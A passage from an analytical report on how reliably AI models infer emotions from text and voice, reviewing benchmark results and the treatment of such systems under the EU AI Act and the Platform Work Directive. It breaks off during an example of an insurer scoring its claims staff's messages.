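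The usual score on such tests is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's attributions that match the correct answer) and recall $R$ (the share of the correct answers that the model finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best systems scored 0.823 on English, averaged over the emotions. This is a good result, and it shows that a model can predict how a message will come across, which is enough for a company that wants to check whether its emails sound angry. Nobody asked the writers what they felt, so the result doesn't show whether a model can identify a writer's actual emotions.

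*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) describes an experiment in which 179 Dutch speakers typed messages to what they believed were customer-service chatbots, though student workers wrote the replies. Each participant then reread one conversation and labelled the emotion in their own messages, choosing from eleven labels plus "neutral". Three outside annotators labelled the same 838 messages.

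The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.61 among the annotators but only 0.21 between the annotators and the participants. So a system could match the annotators well and still often be wrong about the people who wrote the messages.

Part of this gap may come from the set-up. Only the annotators were trained to use the labels. The participants were also acting out scenarios, such as a problem with a flight, so some may have reported the annoyance of the customer they were playing and others their own boredom. About a quarter of them strongly suspected, or knew, that they were talking to a person. Still, studies of real experiences find gaps in the same direction. *CAREBench* (2026) uses 1,000 people's stories about their own lives, which the writers labelled. Five outsiders also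 labelled each of 500 of these stories. The outsiders tended to assign fewer emotions than the writers and to rate negative emotions as slightly less intense.

### Reliability

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, tested language models against writers' own emotion labels. They asked 123 people in the United States to upload recent social media posts, 729 in total, and to select every emotion they believed each post expressed from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six strangers then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed from the writer on at least two of these. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received the same screenshots of the posts and much the same instructions.

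| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Strangers like the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models beat both groups of people, which suggests that they are not especially bad at this by human standards, but their advantage was entirely in recall. They found half of the emotions that authors reported, while the strangers found less than a third. When a model attributed an emotion to a post, the author agreed less than 40% of the time, about as often as with the strangers. Higher recall helps an assistant avoid overlooking a user's distress, but a worker whose employer acts on each label needs high precision, which the models did not improve.

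All of these scores are low partly because the task was hard. With 28 options, a reader who chose "joy" when the author had chosen "excitement" got no credit. Some posts also gave few clues to the author's emotions. One author introduced a pet with "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Many of the worst mismatches were Reddit comments that readers saw without the discussion around them. More than half of the posts also included images, so the test did not cover text alone.

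Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, made the task easier by using only six emotions, but readers still agreed with one another more than with the author. The study collected 7,200 posts that combined text with an image, and three readers labeled each post in a subset of 1,440. Readers matched one another with an F1 of 0.57 and the author with an F1 of 0.47. For joy, the two scores were 0.82 and 0.58. Using the majority vote of the three readers raised the match with the author only to 0.48.

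Pooling the readers' answers should have helped more if the errors were mostly individual carelessness. More likely, the author didn't express everything they felt in the post, which limits what even a better reader could infer. Qwen3-VL, a small open model, scored 0.49 without any training on the task, about the same as the readers.

Bagdon and colleagues also found that readers did much better when they correctly understood the event that had led to the post. This is encouraging for chat assistants, which can use the earlier conversation as context. For example, if a user working on a report writes "I'm fine, I'll just finish it tonight," earlier messages may mention that the deadline was moved, which someone who sees only that sentence would have to guess.

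The best test on real conversations with assistants is less encouraging. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) recorded 200 conversations between 11 people and various language models. The participants could tag any of their turns with one of 20 feelings, such as "jittery" or "nervous", and an intensity. Eleven models then predicted the tags turn by turn. They included some of the leading models of spring 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

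Ten of the eleven models scored between 0.133 and 0.141 on F1, and the last scored 0.106. These scores counted only exact matches, but the list contains near-synonyms, so the researchers also gave partial credit for choosing a similar feeling. That raised the scores only to between 0.227 and 0.278. No human score exists for this part of the test, so the models may have done about as well as anyone could.

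More surprisingly, the choice of model mattered little. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, nearly tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro at the top of the partial-credit ranking, ahead of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Models have become much stronger since then, and some may read emotion better. But if general ability limited these scores, the larger models should already have done clearly better than Haiku.

Models do much better when people set out to describe their feelings. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that ranked first overall in a competition to predict how US service-industry workers rated their own states. The workers had answered the question "How are you feeling?" with either a short essay or a list of feeling words. With GPT-5, the system's predictions correlated at 0.667 with the workers' ratings of how pleasant they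 felt and at 0.554 with their ratings of how activated they felt. Its pleasantness predictions were off by an average of about 0.6 points on a five-point scale.

That is accurate enough to be useful, although nearly half of the texts were just lists of feelings. In a second task, teams had to predict how a worker's rating would change by the next entry. Hryhoryeva and colleagues got their best results by ignoring the text and using only the worker's identity and previous ratings.

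The reliability problem described in the recital also applies to text, but in a milder form. People often state their feelings in writing, and when they do, a model can usually tell at least whether the feeling is pleasant. Models miss a lot when feelings are unstated, and so do human readers.

### Specificity

Annotators in the customer-service experiment agreed almost perfectly on which messages expressed gratitude (alpha = 0.96), probably because people used the same few phrases, such as "thank you". But of the cases where either the annotator or the participant chose gratitude, both chose it in only 28%, and the annotator alone chose it in 56%. Most of the participants in that 56% were presumably just being polite. Others were relieved, which annotators often mistook for gratitude.

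The difference between the emotion a message expresses and the emotion its writer feels matters a great deal at work, where people write politely to colleagues they dislike. A classifier trained on annotators' labels will learn that "thanks so much for your patience" means gratitude, and this will raise its benchmark score even when the writer isn't grateful.

Irony can also make emotion hard to read. Li and colleagues give the example "I love morning classes", which could express joy or annoyance depending on the student. Context usually settles such cases, and modern models are good at using it. Neighbouring emotions are harder to tell apart because they depend on how the writer sees the situation. Tak and colleagues' experiments with models' internal representations showed that whether a model attributes anger or guilt depends partly on whether it represents somebody else as responsible.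 Bagdon and colleagues asked people to rate others' responsibility for the event behind their post, along with 20 other judgements about it. On average, human readers guessed these ratings no better than someone who always gave the average answer. Trained models did somewhat better overall, but were close to that baseline on other people's responsibility.

A system given a worker's complaint about a missed deadline may therefore correctly infer that the worker is upset but misjudge whether they blame the manager. An employer looking for resentful staff would care most about the blame.

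This problem does not arise when a message states the feeling outright, as in "I am furious with my manager". The recital's criticism about lack of specificity therefore applies to some messages and hardly at all to others, and a system that gives both the same kind of label hides the difference.

### Why tests of emotional intelligence are not enough

Some tests seem to show that models understand emotions very well. A typical item briefly describes what happened to someone, and the model has to choose what that person would feel or what would help. For example, Anna's manager moves a deadline forward, Anna works until midnight, and she tells a colleague that she is fine. The expected answer might be "resentful".

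A model that answers correctly does know something about people. But the test's designers have already picked out the relevant facts, and the answer key records what they think a typical person would feel. A real user might be an exception who likes working at night, while Anna is fictional, so nothing about her can contradict the key. The test measures knowledge of emotions in general. Reading a user correctly also requires evidence about that user, which the message may not contain.

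Lubrano and colleagues make a related criticism of existing benchmarks, most of which use invented scenarios, single exchanges or other people's labels. They point out that EQ-Bench scores correlate strongly with scores on general reasoning tests, so the benchmark may not measure anything specific to emotion.

Their own results also suggest that emotional intelligence isn't a single ability in these models. Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting which of three replies a user would prefer, but came last at predicting users' yes-or-no judgements about how the assistant should behave. In conversations that left people in a worse mood, the models were at their worst at naming feelings but at their best at predicting the preferred reply. An assistant can apparently reply suitably to someone even when it has misidentified their emotion. That is good for users, but it means a helpful reply doesn't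 show that the assistant could reliably label emotions for anyone else.

A convincing label may not match the emotion the writer reported. In *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), three expert coders compared the emotion a writer had reported with the one a language model had predicted, and picked the better description. By majority vote, they chose the model's in 43.7% of cases and the writer's in 40.0%. They often preferred the model's labels because these were more specific or fitted definitions of the emotion better. A personnel department that checked an emotion classifier by reading a sample of messages could therefore find its labels excellent, even where the employees who wrote the messages would have disagreed.

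When a writer and a stranger disagree about what the writer felt, the writer usually has more evidence. But writers can also be wrong about their own feelings, reluctant to report them, or in a hurry to finish a survey. Li and colleagues had no independent way to check the labels in their data, so they kept some that looked dubious.

### Generalisability

The multilingual competition produced very uneven results. These are the best scores in the main task for some of its languages:

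| Language | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.926 |
| Russian | 0.901 |
| English | 0.823 |
| Romanian | 0.794 |
| German | 0.740 |
| Swedish | 0.626 |
| Yoruba | 0.461 |
| Swahili | 0.386 |
| Emakhuwa (Mozambique) | 0.325 |

The texts were collected differently across languages, so these results are not a reliable ranking of how well models understand each one. For Hindi, annotators made up emotional sentences on given topics, which presumably made the emotions easy to spot. For Emakhuwa and Yoruba, emotional social media posts were scarce, so the organisers had to use news and headlines, which can give little evidence of what the author felt, as with a headline about a flood.

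But the choice of texts probably doesn't explain all the differences. Participants had more training examples in Swahili than in English, so a shortage of competition examples cannot explain Swahili's low score. General language models have seen far less Swahili than English, which very likely contributes. Even among EU languages, the best Swedish system scored well below the best English one, though Swedish had fewer than half as many training examples.

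All of these scores measure agreement with annotators from the same language community. The competition had no self-reports, so the scores don't show whether a model is less accurate about what a Swahili speaker feels than about what an English speaker feels. The studies that do have self-reports use mainly English or, in one case, Dutch. The recital's concern about generalisability therefore applies to perceived emotion, but it is largely untested for felt emotion across languages and cultures.

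### Discriminatory outcomes

An emotion classifier can treat groups unequally by making more mistakes about some groups than others, or by assigning different emotions to people who write the same thing. For example, it might label a blunt message as angry if a man sent it and as upset if a woman did.

In the recent evidence, the largest gap in how accurately models read different groups' emotions is between people with and without a mental health diagnosis. In Lubrano and colleagues' study, five of the eleven participants reported at least one diagnosis, such as depression, anxiety, autism or ADHD. The models' average partial-credit score was 0.202 for these five and 0.310 for the other six, a large effect by the usual statistical conventions. All eleven models scored lower for the participants with a diagnosis.

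The study also compared only five people with six. The researchers analyzed the 200 conversations rather than the individual participants, but one or two people with unusual tagging habits could have produced much of the difference. The researchers suspect that the list of 20 feelings suits people with these diagnoses less well. If so, some of the fault lies with the labels and not the models. A larger study should test this soon, because people with mental health problems are among those an emotion classifier used at work could harm most.

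Ifländer and colleagues cite studies in which models misattributed emotions to whole groups defined by gender, religion or dialect. They focus on why this is wrong rather than on how large the effects are. They treat it as an "emotional injustice", a philosophers' term for dismissing a group's emotions through a pattern of misreading, and worry that people who expect to be misread will censor what they express. That seems plausible at work, where people who know that software tends to label their writing as angry have a reason to write differently.

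Li and colleagues provide less direct evidence on race and gender. Strangers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race read the emotions in posts slightly better than strangers who did not (F1 scores of 0.32 and 0.28). So understanding some of what people express depends on a shared background, and a model trained mostly on one group's writing may read other groups less accurately. However, the study had too few posts from each group to test whether the models did.

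The paper tested whether telling a model the writer's age, gender and race made it more accurate. The improvement was statistically significant but tiny, and the median F1 stayed at 0.40. This removes the main justification for giving deployed systems that information. Leaving it out also helps prevent stereotyping, because a model can hardly apply a stereotype about women without information about the writer's gender.

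In this respect text is safer than video, which shows a person's age and skin colour whether or not the system needs them. But a message can still reveal its writer's background through a name, a dialect or a mention of a mosque, and an assistant with memory may have stored far more about them. Removing the dialect from a message would also change the writer's wording.

The evidence of discrimination in reading emotion from text is strong for language, suggestive for mental health, and incomplete for gender, race and religion when the standard is what people say they feel. The recital's concern is reasonable on this evidence, but so far it rests more on expectations about these systems than on measured harm to workers or students.

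### What a conversation adds

In conversation, a chat assistant can ask whether it has read a user's emotion correctly, which isn't possible when a camera only observes the user's face. If the assistant replies, "It sounds as if you're annoyed about the deadline," the user can write back, "No, just tired."

Researchers have only begun to measure how much follow-up questions help. *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* (2026) adds a chatbot to a system for recording emotions, on the hypothesis that such questions would help people work out and describe unclear feelings. If the hypothesis is right, people report their emotions better and the system needs to infer very little.

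Having more of a conversation to read doesn't seem to help models much. In Lubrano and colleagues' test, the models read emotion slightly better in the middle of a conversation than at the start or end. Most of the models did no better overall when they were also given the participant's psychological profile. But they were reading people's conversations with other assistants, so they couldn't ask the participants anything. An assistant that can ask questions might do better, but no study here has tested that.

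Users can also hide what they feel, and it is easier to type "I'm fine" than to say it convincingly. Li and colleagues found many posts that contained emotional language but that their writers had labelled "neutral". Some of these writers may have been exaggerating for an audience, and others may not have wanted to tell a researcher how they felt. Either way, a system that relies on the words would have attributed a feeling that the writer didn't acknowledge.

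A user can correct an assistant that mentions its guess about their emotions, but not one that silently changes its tone or a classifier that scores messages for an employer. Like the strangers in these experiments, the employer's classifier receives only the text, cannot ask the writer about it, and gets no feedback on whether it was right. If its developers trained it on annotators' labels, they have probably never checked its results against writers' own accounts of what they felt. Errors also matter more when a system looks for something rare, such as a suicidal crisis, because most of its alarms may be false even if it is fairly accurate.

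The scientific objection to emotion inference is stronger against monitoring workers' or students' messages than against an assistant that asks users how they feel.

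## When the user speaks instead of typing

A user who says "I'm fine, I'll just finish it tonight" reveals more than one who types it. Their voice may be flat or clipped, or they may sigh before "fine". Some voice assistants discard these cues before a language model composes the reply, and others keep them. Under the European Commission's interpretation of the AI Act, this design choice can determine whether inferring the user's mood counts as text analysis or emotion recognition.

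### What the products do with tone of voice

The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply to the transcript, and another model read the reply aloud. The language model therefore didn't receive sounds such as a sigh. OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) that information could get lost between the models.

Advanced Voice Mode, which OpenAI launched in 2024, handled audio within a single model, so tone could influence the reply directly. GPT-Live replaced it as the default in July 2026. It listens and speaks at the same time, and decides many times per second whether to talk, wait or interrupt. According to OpenAI, more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, including those who only dictate.

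OpenAI's published material doesn't explain whether GPT-Live infers feelings from a user's tone. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a model that follows pauses, interruptions and changes in pace, all of which can be signs of mood. OpenAI had testers probe the model for problems such as identifying sensitive traits and encouraging emotional reliance, but the card reports no test of whether, or how accurately, it reads emotion from a voice. In its marketing to developers, OpenAI says its GPT-Realtime-2 model can sound empathetic with frustrated users, according to The Decoder. That requires detecting frustration, though the user's words alone may be enough.

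Google is more explicit. Google Cloud's developer page *Configure Gemini capabilities* describes a setting called Affective Dialog, with which the model "attempts to understand and respond based on the tone of voice" and the user's emotional expressions. Google says that developers need the setting only for an older model, Gemini 2.5, and that the instructions don't apply to the newer Gemini 3.8 Live. It says the newer model includes a different feature, which lets the model stay silent until a relevant topic comes up, but it doesn't say the same of Affective Dialog. Google may therefore have built the behaviour into the newer model or dropped it.

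Google's consumer app is harder to assess. Android Authority's *Gemini Live's native audio model helps it speak more like a human* (2025) reports that the app moved to a model that processes sound directly, probably Gemini 2.5. The article mostly describes changes to the assistant's own voice, such as its speed and accent.

OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* lists a Standard mode that transcribes speech before generating a reply, so the model that answers doesn't receive the user's tone of voice. OpenAI will retire Standard and Advanced on 11 December 2026 and switch everyone to Live. After that, users who want ChatGPT to answer only their words will have to type or use Dictation, which lets them edit the transcript before sending it. OpenAI deletes audio from Standard after transcription unless the user has agreed to share it for training, but it stores audio clips from Live for 30 days.

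### What companies withheld in the EU

When OpenAI launched Advanced Voice Mode for paying users in September 2024, it left out the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The Decoder suggested that this might be because the mode could recognise emotions, which the publication thought the AI Act would prohibit. OpenAI denied that the Act was responsible. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s Advanced Voice mode is unavailable in the EU* (2024) reports that the company blamed external reviews that some regions require before a launch.

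The order of the European launch supports OpenAI's denial. By early October, OpenAI had begun offering the mode in Europe to Teams, Enterprise and Edu customers, while individual Plus subscribers were still waiting. A company worried about a ban that covers only workplaces and education would have started with individual subscribers. The ban also wasn't yet in effect, and two of the excluded countries, the UK and Switzerland, are not bound by EU law.

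OpenAI announced a global launch of GPT-Live and offers it to businesses and universities. Its help page says the available options may depend on region, but lists no restriction for the EU. However, OpenAI's guidance page *EU AI Act* forbids customers from using its services to infer emotions in workplace or educational settings, unless a medical or safety exception applies.

OpenAI's rule on inferring emotions isn't limited to biometric data, although the next item on its list, about categorising people, does mention such data. An employer that had ChatGPT score typed messages for frustration would therefore seem to break OpenAI's rule, even though the Commission considers this legal. The employer could reply that OpenAI forbids only "prohibited practices under the EU AI Act", and that the same page recommends the Commission's guidance. OpenAI was probably just paraphrasing the Act.

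### One sentence, nine situations

Suppose a company sells a tool for tracking people's moods that labels the author of "I'm fine, I'll just finish it tonight" as resentful. One version uses only the typed words. A second also uses keystroke timing (the intervals between key presses), so it detects that the user paused for eight seconds before "fine". A third analyses the sound of the spoken sentence. Nobody has a medical or safety reason for using the tool.

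| What the tool analyses | Private use at home | Employer, on its staff | School, on its students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed words only | Legal; no duties specific to emotion | Legal according to the Commission; illegal under Article 5(1)(f) as worded | Legal according to the Commission; illegal under Article 5(1)(f) as worded |
| Typed words and keystroke timing | Legal with notice; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Illegal | Illegal |
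| Spoken words and tone of voice | Legal with notice; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Illegal | Illegal |

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeats the definitions in the Commission's guidelines on the ban. It lists inferring emotions from the way a person types as an example of using biometric data. Like those guidelines, it does not treat the typed text itself as biometric.

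A mood diary used at home is not an emotion recognition system if it only labels typed entries, but it becomes one if it also infers mood from keystroke timing. If the diary converses, its provider must make clear that the user is talking to a machine, whether or not it infers emotion. A diary that listens to the user's voice is almost the same product as the Commission's closest example, a smart watch that uses voice and heart rate to infer whether its owner is sad or bored and to suggest ways to feel better. The Commission classifies the watch as high-risk and considers it irrelevant that only the owner sees the results.

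For an employer, the Act's wording and the Commission's interpretation differ on the typed version. The Act's separate high-risk rules for software that manages workers could still apply. If the tool also uses keystroke timing to infer mood, it is illegal under either interpretation. But if the employer records the timing only to check that the right person is logged in, and the mood tracker never uses it, the inference relies on the words alone and the first row of the table applies. Employees would struggle to find out which their employer was doing. Analysing the sound of an employee's voice for resentment is plainly illegal.

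The same limits apply to schools as to employers. A school may not require students to take an online test that infers anxiety from their typing rhythm, or an oral exercise that scores how nervous they sound. But according to the Commission, it may run their typed answers through an emotion classifier, subject to the Act's other rules on education.

### Duties for biometric systems that remain legal

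Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and point 1(c) covers AI systems intended for emotion recognition. The European Commission says these systems are included because they are intrusive, partly because biometric data is sensitive, and because of the same scientific doubts that support the ban. One of its examples is a call centre that analyses customers' pitch and volume to decide when to pass an angry caller to a human agent. Such a system is high-risk whether or not it can identify the caller.

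Article 6(3) can exempt a system from the high-risk duties if it does not materially influence decisions and fits one of four descriptions. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files, or a preparatory task, such as indexing them. It may instead improve the result of work a human has already finished, or detect deviations from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing the human's judgement.

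Even a system that fits one of these descriptions remains high-risk if it carries out profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person. This is very close to a definition of emotion recognition, which evaluates a person's emotions from biometric data, and the Act defines biometric data as personal data. Nearly all providers of these systems therefore probably can't use the exemption. A provider that tries to use it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

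The Commission's texts differ slightly on this. Under the draft, emotion recognition that isn't banned is high-risk unless Article 6(3) exempts it. In its transparency guidelines, approved in July 2026, the European Commission (2026) states that all emotion recognition systems are high-risk unless the Act prohibits them. The difference hardly matters in practice, because emotion recognition is nearly always profiling, which Article 6(3) doesn't exempt.

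The European Commission published draft classification guidelines in May 2026 and had not finalised them by early December. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and expects a final version by the end of the year. Providers have until 2 December 2027 to meet the high-risk duties for emotion recognition, which the 2026 amendment to the Act postponed from August 2026. Systems already on the market before a cut-off date are exempt until their designs change significantly. The draft guidelines predate the amendment and still give that cut-off as 2 August 2026. Voice assistants change so often that few would stay exempt for long.

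Article 50(3) requires deployers of emotion recognition systems to inform everyone exposed to them, including children, no later than the first exposure. This duty was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026. It also applies if the deployer analyses recordings afterwards, so a company that kept customers' audio and ran it through an emotion classifier a month later would have to tell those customers.

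The notice can be short. According to the European Commission, the deployer must disclose that the system is operating, but the AI Act doesn't require it to explain why. Article 50(3) also doesn't require telling people what emotion the system inferred. Data protection law may require more. The Commission gives the example of a pop-up before a computer game that tells players the game records their faces and captures their emotions. The fine for giving no notice can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

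The notice duty falls on deployers, and someone who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer, so it is slightly unclear who has to notify a person talking to an assistant at home. In the game example, the player is also a private individual, and the Commission still expects somebody to show the pop-up. This suggests that somebody has to notify the person at home too, most likely the company running the service.

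The Commission says notice works together with the high-risk safeguards, but most of those safeguards don't apply until December 2027. A customer may therefore learn that a shop's system is inferring emotions from voices before the Act requires anyone to check that the system works.

### An assistant that reads tone incidentally

All nine results are based on the assumption that the tool was built to track moods. ChatGPT and Gemini were not, even if their voice modes respond to how a user sounds. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as AI "for the purpose of" identifying or inferring emotions. Neither the Act nor the Commission settles whether a general assistant that does this incidentally has that purpose.

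The case against including such assistants starts from the Act's definition of intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The European Commission concludes that a system cannot be high-risk if this purpose doesn't include a use on the high-risk list. OpenAI presents GPT-Live as a way to get answers, practise languages and chat. On this view, a model that slows down because the user sounds upset is just holding a conversation.

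But if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission deems its intended purpose to include them, especially when they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the company's other material promotes them. OpenAI's guidance on the Act rules out inferring emotions at work and in education, but doesn't mention a shop that uses a voice model to gauge its customers' moods. Taken literally, the Commission's test could make almost any capable voice assistant high-risk. That seems too broad, and the final version may narrow it.

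The test also leaves open whether the assistant is recognising emotions, in the legal sense, each time it softens its voice. It may not be, even if a shop could use it to measure moods. The Act's exception for merely detecting an obvious expression helps, because Recital 18 also applies it to a raised voice or a whisper. An assistant may therefore whisper back to a user who whispers, but if it infers from the whisper that the user is frightened, the exception no longer applies. An outsider would struggle to tell these two cases apart in a model that processes sound directly and produces no label.

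Under the most sensible interpretation, what the provider offers determines whether an assistant fits the definition. Google's documentation describes Affective Dialog as an attempt to understand users' emotional expressions and respond to them, so an assistant with that setting on fits fairly well. A general assistant probably doesn't fit if its maker neither advertises nor deliberately develops such a feature. If a business then instructs that assistant to log each caller's mood, it has changed the assistant's purpose. A business that makes a system high-risk in this way can take on the provider's duties under Article 25(1).

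Under this interpretation, a company that documents how its assistant responds to tone may face more duties than a competitor whose assistant behaves identically but is undocumented. Regulators could reduce this problem by testing products instead of relying on descriptions, and the Commission's attention to foreseeable uses gives them some basis for doing so.

Purpose matters even more for voice assistants at work. The Commission's footnote about systems capable of inferring emotions posed little risk to text-only assistants, but it could also cover a model that hears an employee's voice. If capability were enough, OpenAI might be breaking the law by selling ChatGPT Voice to European employers. A court would more likely require that the provider or employer intends the inference, because otherwise the law would prohibit ordinary voice software.

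European Commission officials write in a draft that the Act does not automatically classify language-based companion chatbots as high-risk, but that a companion could be high-risk if its provider intends it to infer emotions from voice or video calls. The same companion could therefore fall under the emotion rules during a call but not in a typed chat.

### Whether a transcript is text

An employer that cannot legally analyse the sound of its employees' voices could transcribe their calls and analyse the words. In its examples, the Commission treats vocal tone as biometric data but not typed text, and none of the examples covers transcribed speech.

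A transcript that contains only words should probably count as text. "I'm fine, I'll just finish it tonight" reads the same whether the employee typed or spoke it, and the transcript keeps nothing of the employee's voice. One could argue that transcription is itself technical processing of a voice, so its result might fit the Act's broad definition of biometric data. But that reading would be too broad, because it would make every dictated letter biometric data.

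A better argument comes from the draft's rule against splitting a system up to avoid classification. The European Commission treats several connected AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. Together, a transcriber and an emotion classifier take in a voice and output an emotion label. But the definition depends on what the inference is based on, which here is words. The rule would be more useful against a transcriber that adds notes such as "sighs" or "long pause", since these preserve information from the voice in the text. An emotion classifier that used such notes would be inferring emotions partly from biometric data, however its maker described it.

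### Whether the boundary follows a difference in risk

People have more control over their words than over their biometric signals. A user can delete "I'm furious" and type "I'm fine", but few people can reliably keep resentment out of their voice, and hardly anyone thinks about the rhythm of their typing. A system that uses these signals can infer an emotion the person was trying to keep private. This is a good reason to regulate it more strictly, and a better one than the general sensitivity of biometric data.

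The legal boundary only roughly matches this difference. Many employees have to write to colleagues all day, and a language model can use what they wrote last week to interpret what they write now. Their messages may also reveal whom they resent and why, which an employer would find far more useful than a tense voice. Keystroke timing doesn't provide that detail, and a pause before typing "fine" could just as easily be caused by an interruption.

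Yet under the Commission's interpretation, a workplace tool that legally infers emotions from words becomes illegal if it also uses their timing. An employer could turn off the timing analysis and keep using the tool legally, while losing very little information about its staff.

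## Employers, schools and the written messages of workers and students

An employer who learns from an email that someone is resentful can pass that person over for promotion just as easily as one who hears it in their voice. So unequal power, the fourth reason behind the ban, does not justify treating text differently. EU legislators seem to have accepted this for one group of workers. In October 2024, about four months after signing the AI Act, they adopted a law on work obtained through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, and its rule on emotions is not limited to biometric data.

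### What platforms may not do

Article 7, point (a), of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, forbids platforms to use automated systems to "process any personal data on the emotional or psychological state" of someone doing platform work. Point (e) forbids processing any personal data to infer certain listed characteristics, including emotional or psychological state, religion, health and trade union membership.

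Point (a) covers processing data on a person's emotional state, and point (e) covers inferring that state. If a courier writes to the platform, "That customer frightened me", the platform has such data without having inferred anything, so point (a) applies. If its software concludes from a week of short replies that the courier is resentful, point (e) applies too, as it would if the software had used voice or delivery times instead. Point (b) also bars the platform from processing data from couriers' private conversations with one another, whatever they are about.

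Article 7 mentions biometric data only in a separate ban on identifying people by searching a biometric database. Recital 42 describes a broader category, "biometrics-based data", which includes facial expressions, voice and keystrokes. This category is very close to the AI Act's definition of biometric data, but Article 7 doesn't use it. The legislators could therefore have limited the rule on emotions to biometric data, but did not.

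Differences in wording between the two laws are weak evidence of whether the AI Act's ban covers text, because the laws were negotiated separately. Someone who thinks it does could argue that the same institutions write "biometric" when they want to limit a rule to biometric data. The European Commission could answer that they write "any personal data" when they want a rule to be that broad, and that Article 5(1)(f) doesn't use that phrase.

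The directive is better evidence about the reasons than about the wording. According to Recital 39, platform workers often can't refuse consent "without detriment to their contractual relationship", because of their power imbalance with the platform. Recital 40 lists the forbidden kinds of processing. Neither recital contains doubts about whether emotion inference works, so the case for the rule would still hold if the technology were perfectly accurate.

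### Who is covered

Under Article 2, a digital labour platform provides a service at least partly online and at a customer's request, organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and uses automated systems to monitor the workers or make decisions about them. These workers can include cleaners and people who tag images from home, as well as drivers and couriers. Many of the directive's rights belong only to people with an employment relationship, but Article 7 also protects the genuinely self-employed and applies from the start of recruitment.

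About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The EU's Platform Work Directive excludes services whose main purpose is sharing assets, such as short-term lets, though some published descriptions of the platform economy include Airbnb.

The rule covers automated systems whether or not they count as AI. A script that counts angry words from a fixed list is probably too simple to fall under the AI Act, but a platform that ran one on its couriers' messages would still break Article 7.

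### Where the rule goes too far

Article 7 of the directive has no exception for medical or safety reasons. A ride-hailing app that detected a driver's exhaustion and told them to stop might be inferring a psychological state or a state of health, and the directive forbids inferring either. The AI Act would allow the same warning because it doesn't treat fatigue as an emotion. The legislators probably didn't intend the directive to prevent such warnings.

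The rule also creates a less obvious problem for support chats, because Article 7(3) extends it to any automated system that makes or supports decisions affecting these workers, however slightly. Suppose a platform's assistant decides whether couriers may cancel a delivery without a penalty, and a courier types, "He threatened me and I'm terrified." Read literally, the rule bars the assistant from processing the words "I'm terrified," although they help explain the request and a language model can't easily ignore them.

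A court would probably try to avoid this result, perhaps by asking whether the platform used the inferred emotion for anything beyond understanding the message. A cautious platform could pass conversations with frightened couriers to a human, which many of the couriers would prefer.

Data protection authorities enforce Article 7, and under Recital 64 they can impose fines up to the GDPR's top limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is lower than the AI Act's maximum for prohibited practices, but still a substantial fine for a delivery company.

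### How many countries have adopted it

The AI Act applies directly, but the directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász's Hungarian article *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), which is based on EUobserver's count. About ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already complied with parts of the directive.

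On the day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli found no published draft in eight countries, including Germany and Denmark. France's labour minister had already said that France would be late. Angene (2026), in *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)*, notes that Germany's government was still drafting in May and didn't plan to extend the rules beyond platform work.

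These counts record only whether a country has passed a law, so they don't show whether the law reproduces Article 7 faithfully. Most of the public argument is about who counts as an employee. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that unions fear some governments will use implementation to weaken existing labour law.

The delay matters because a directive doesn't by itself create duties for private companies. A courier in Berlin can't yet sue a platform for breaking Article 7, while a courier in Milan who works for the same platform may be able to. The Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for being late to implement a directive on whistleblowers.

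Older law can still apply to platforms in the meantime. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems. That case was about dismissals, so a regulator would need a different argument against a platform that only kept frustration scores.

### An employee whose messages are scored

Suppose an insurer gives its claims staff an assistant for drafting letters. The assistant also scores each employee's messages for frustration and sends managers a weekly figure. The insurer isn't a platform, so the Platform Work Directive doesn't protect its staff. Under the Commission's interpretation of the AI Act, the ban on inferring emotions at work doesn't protect them either, because the assistant uses only text.

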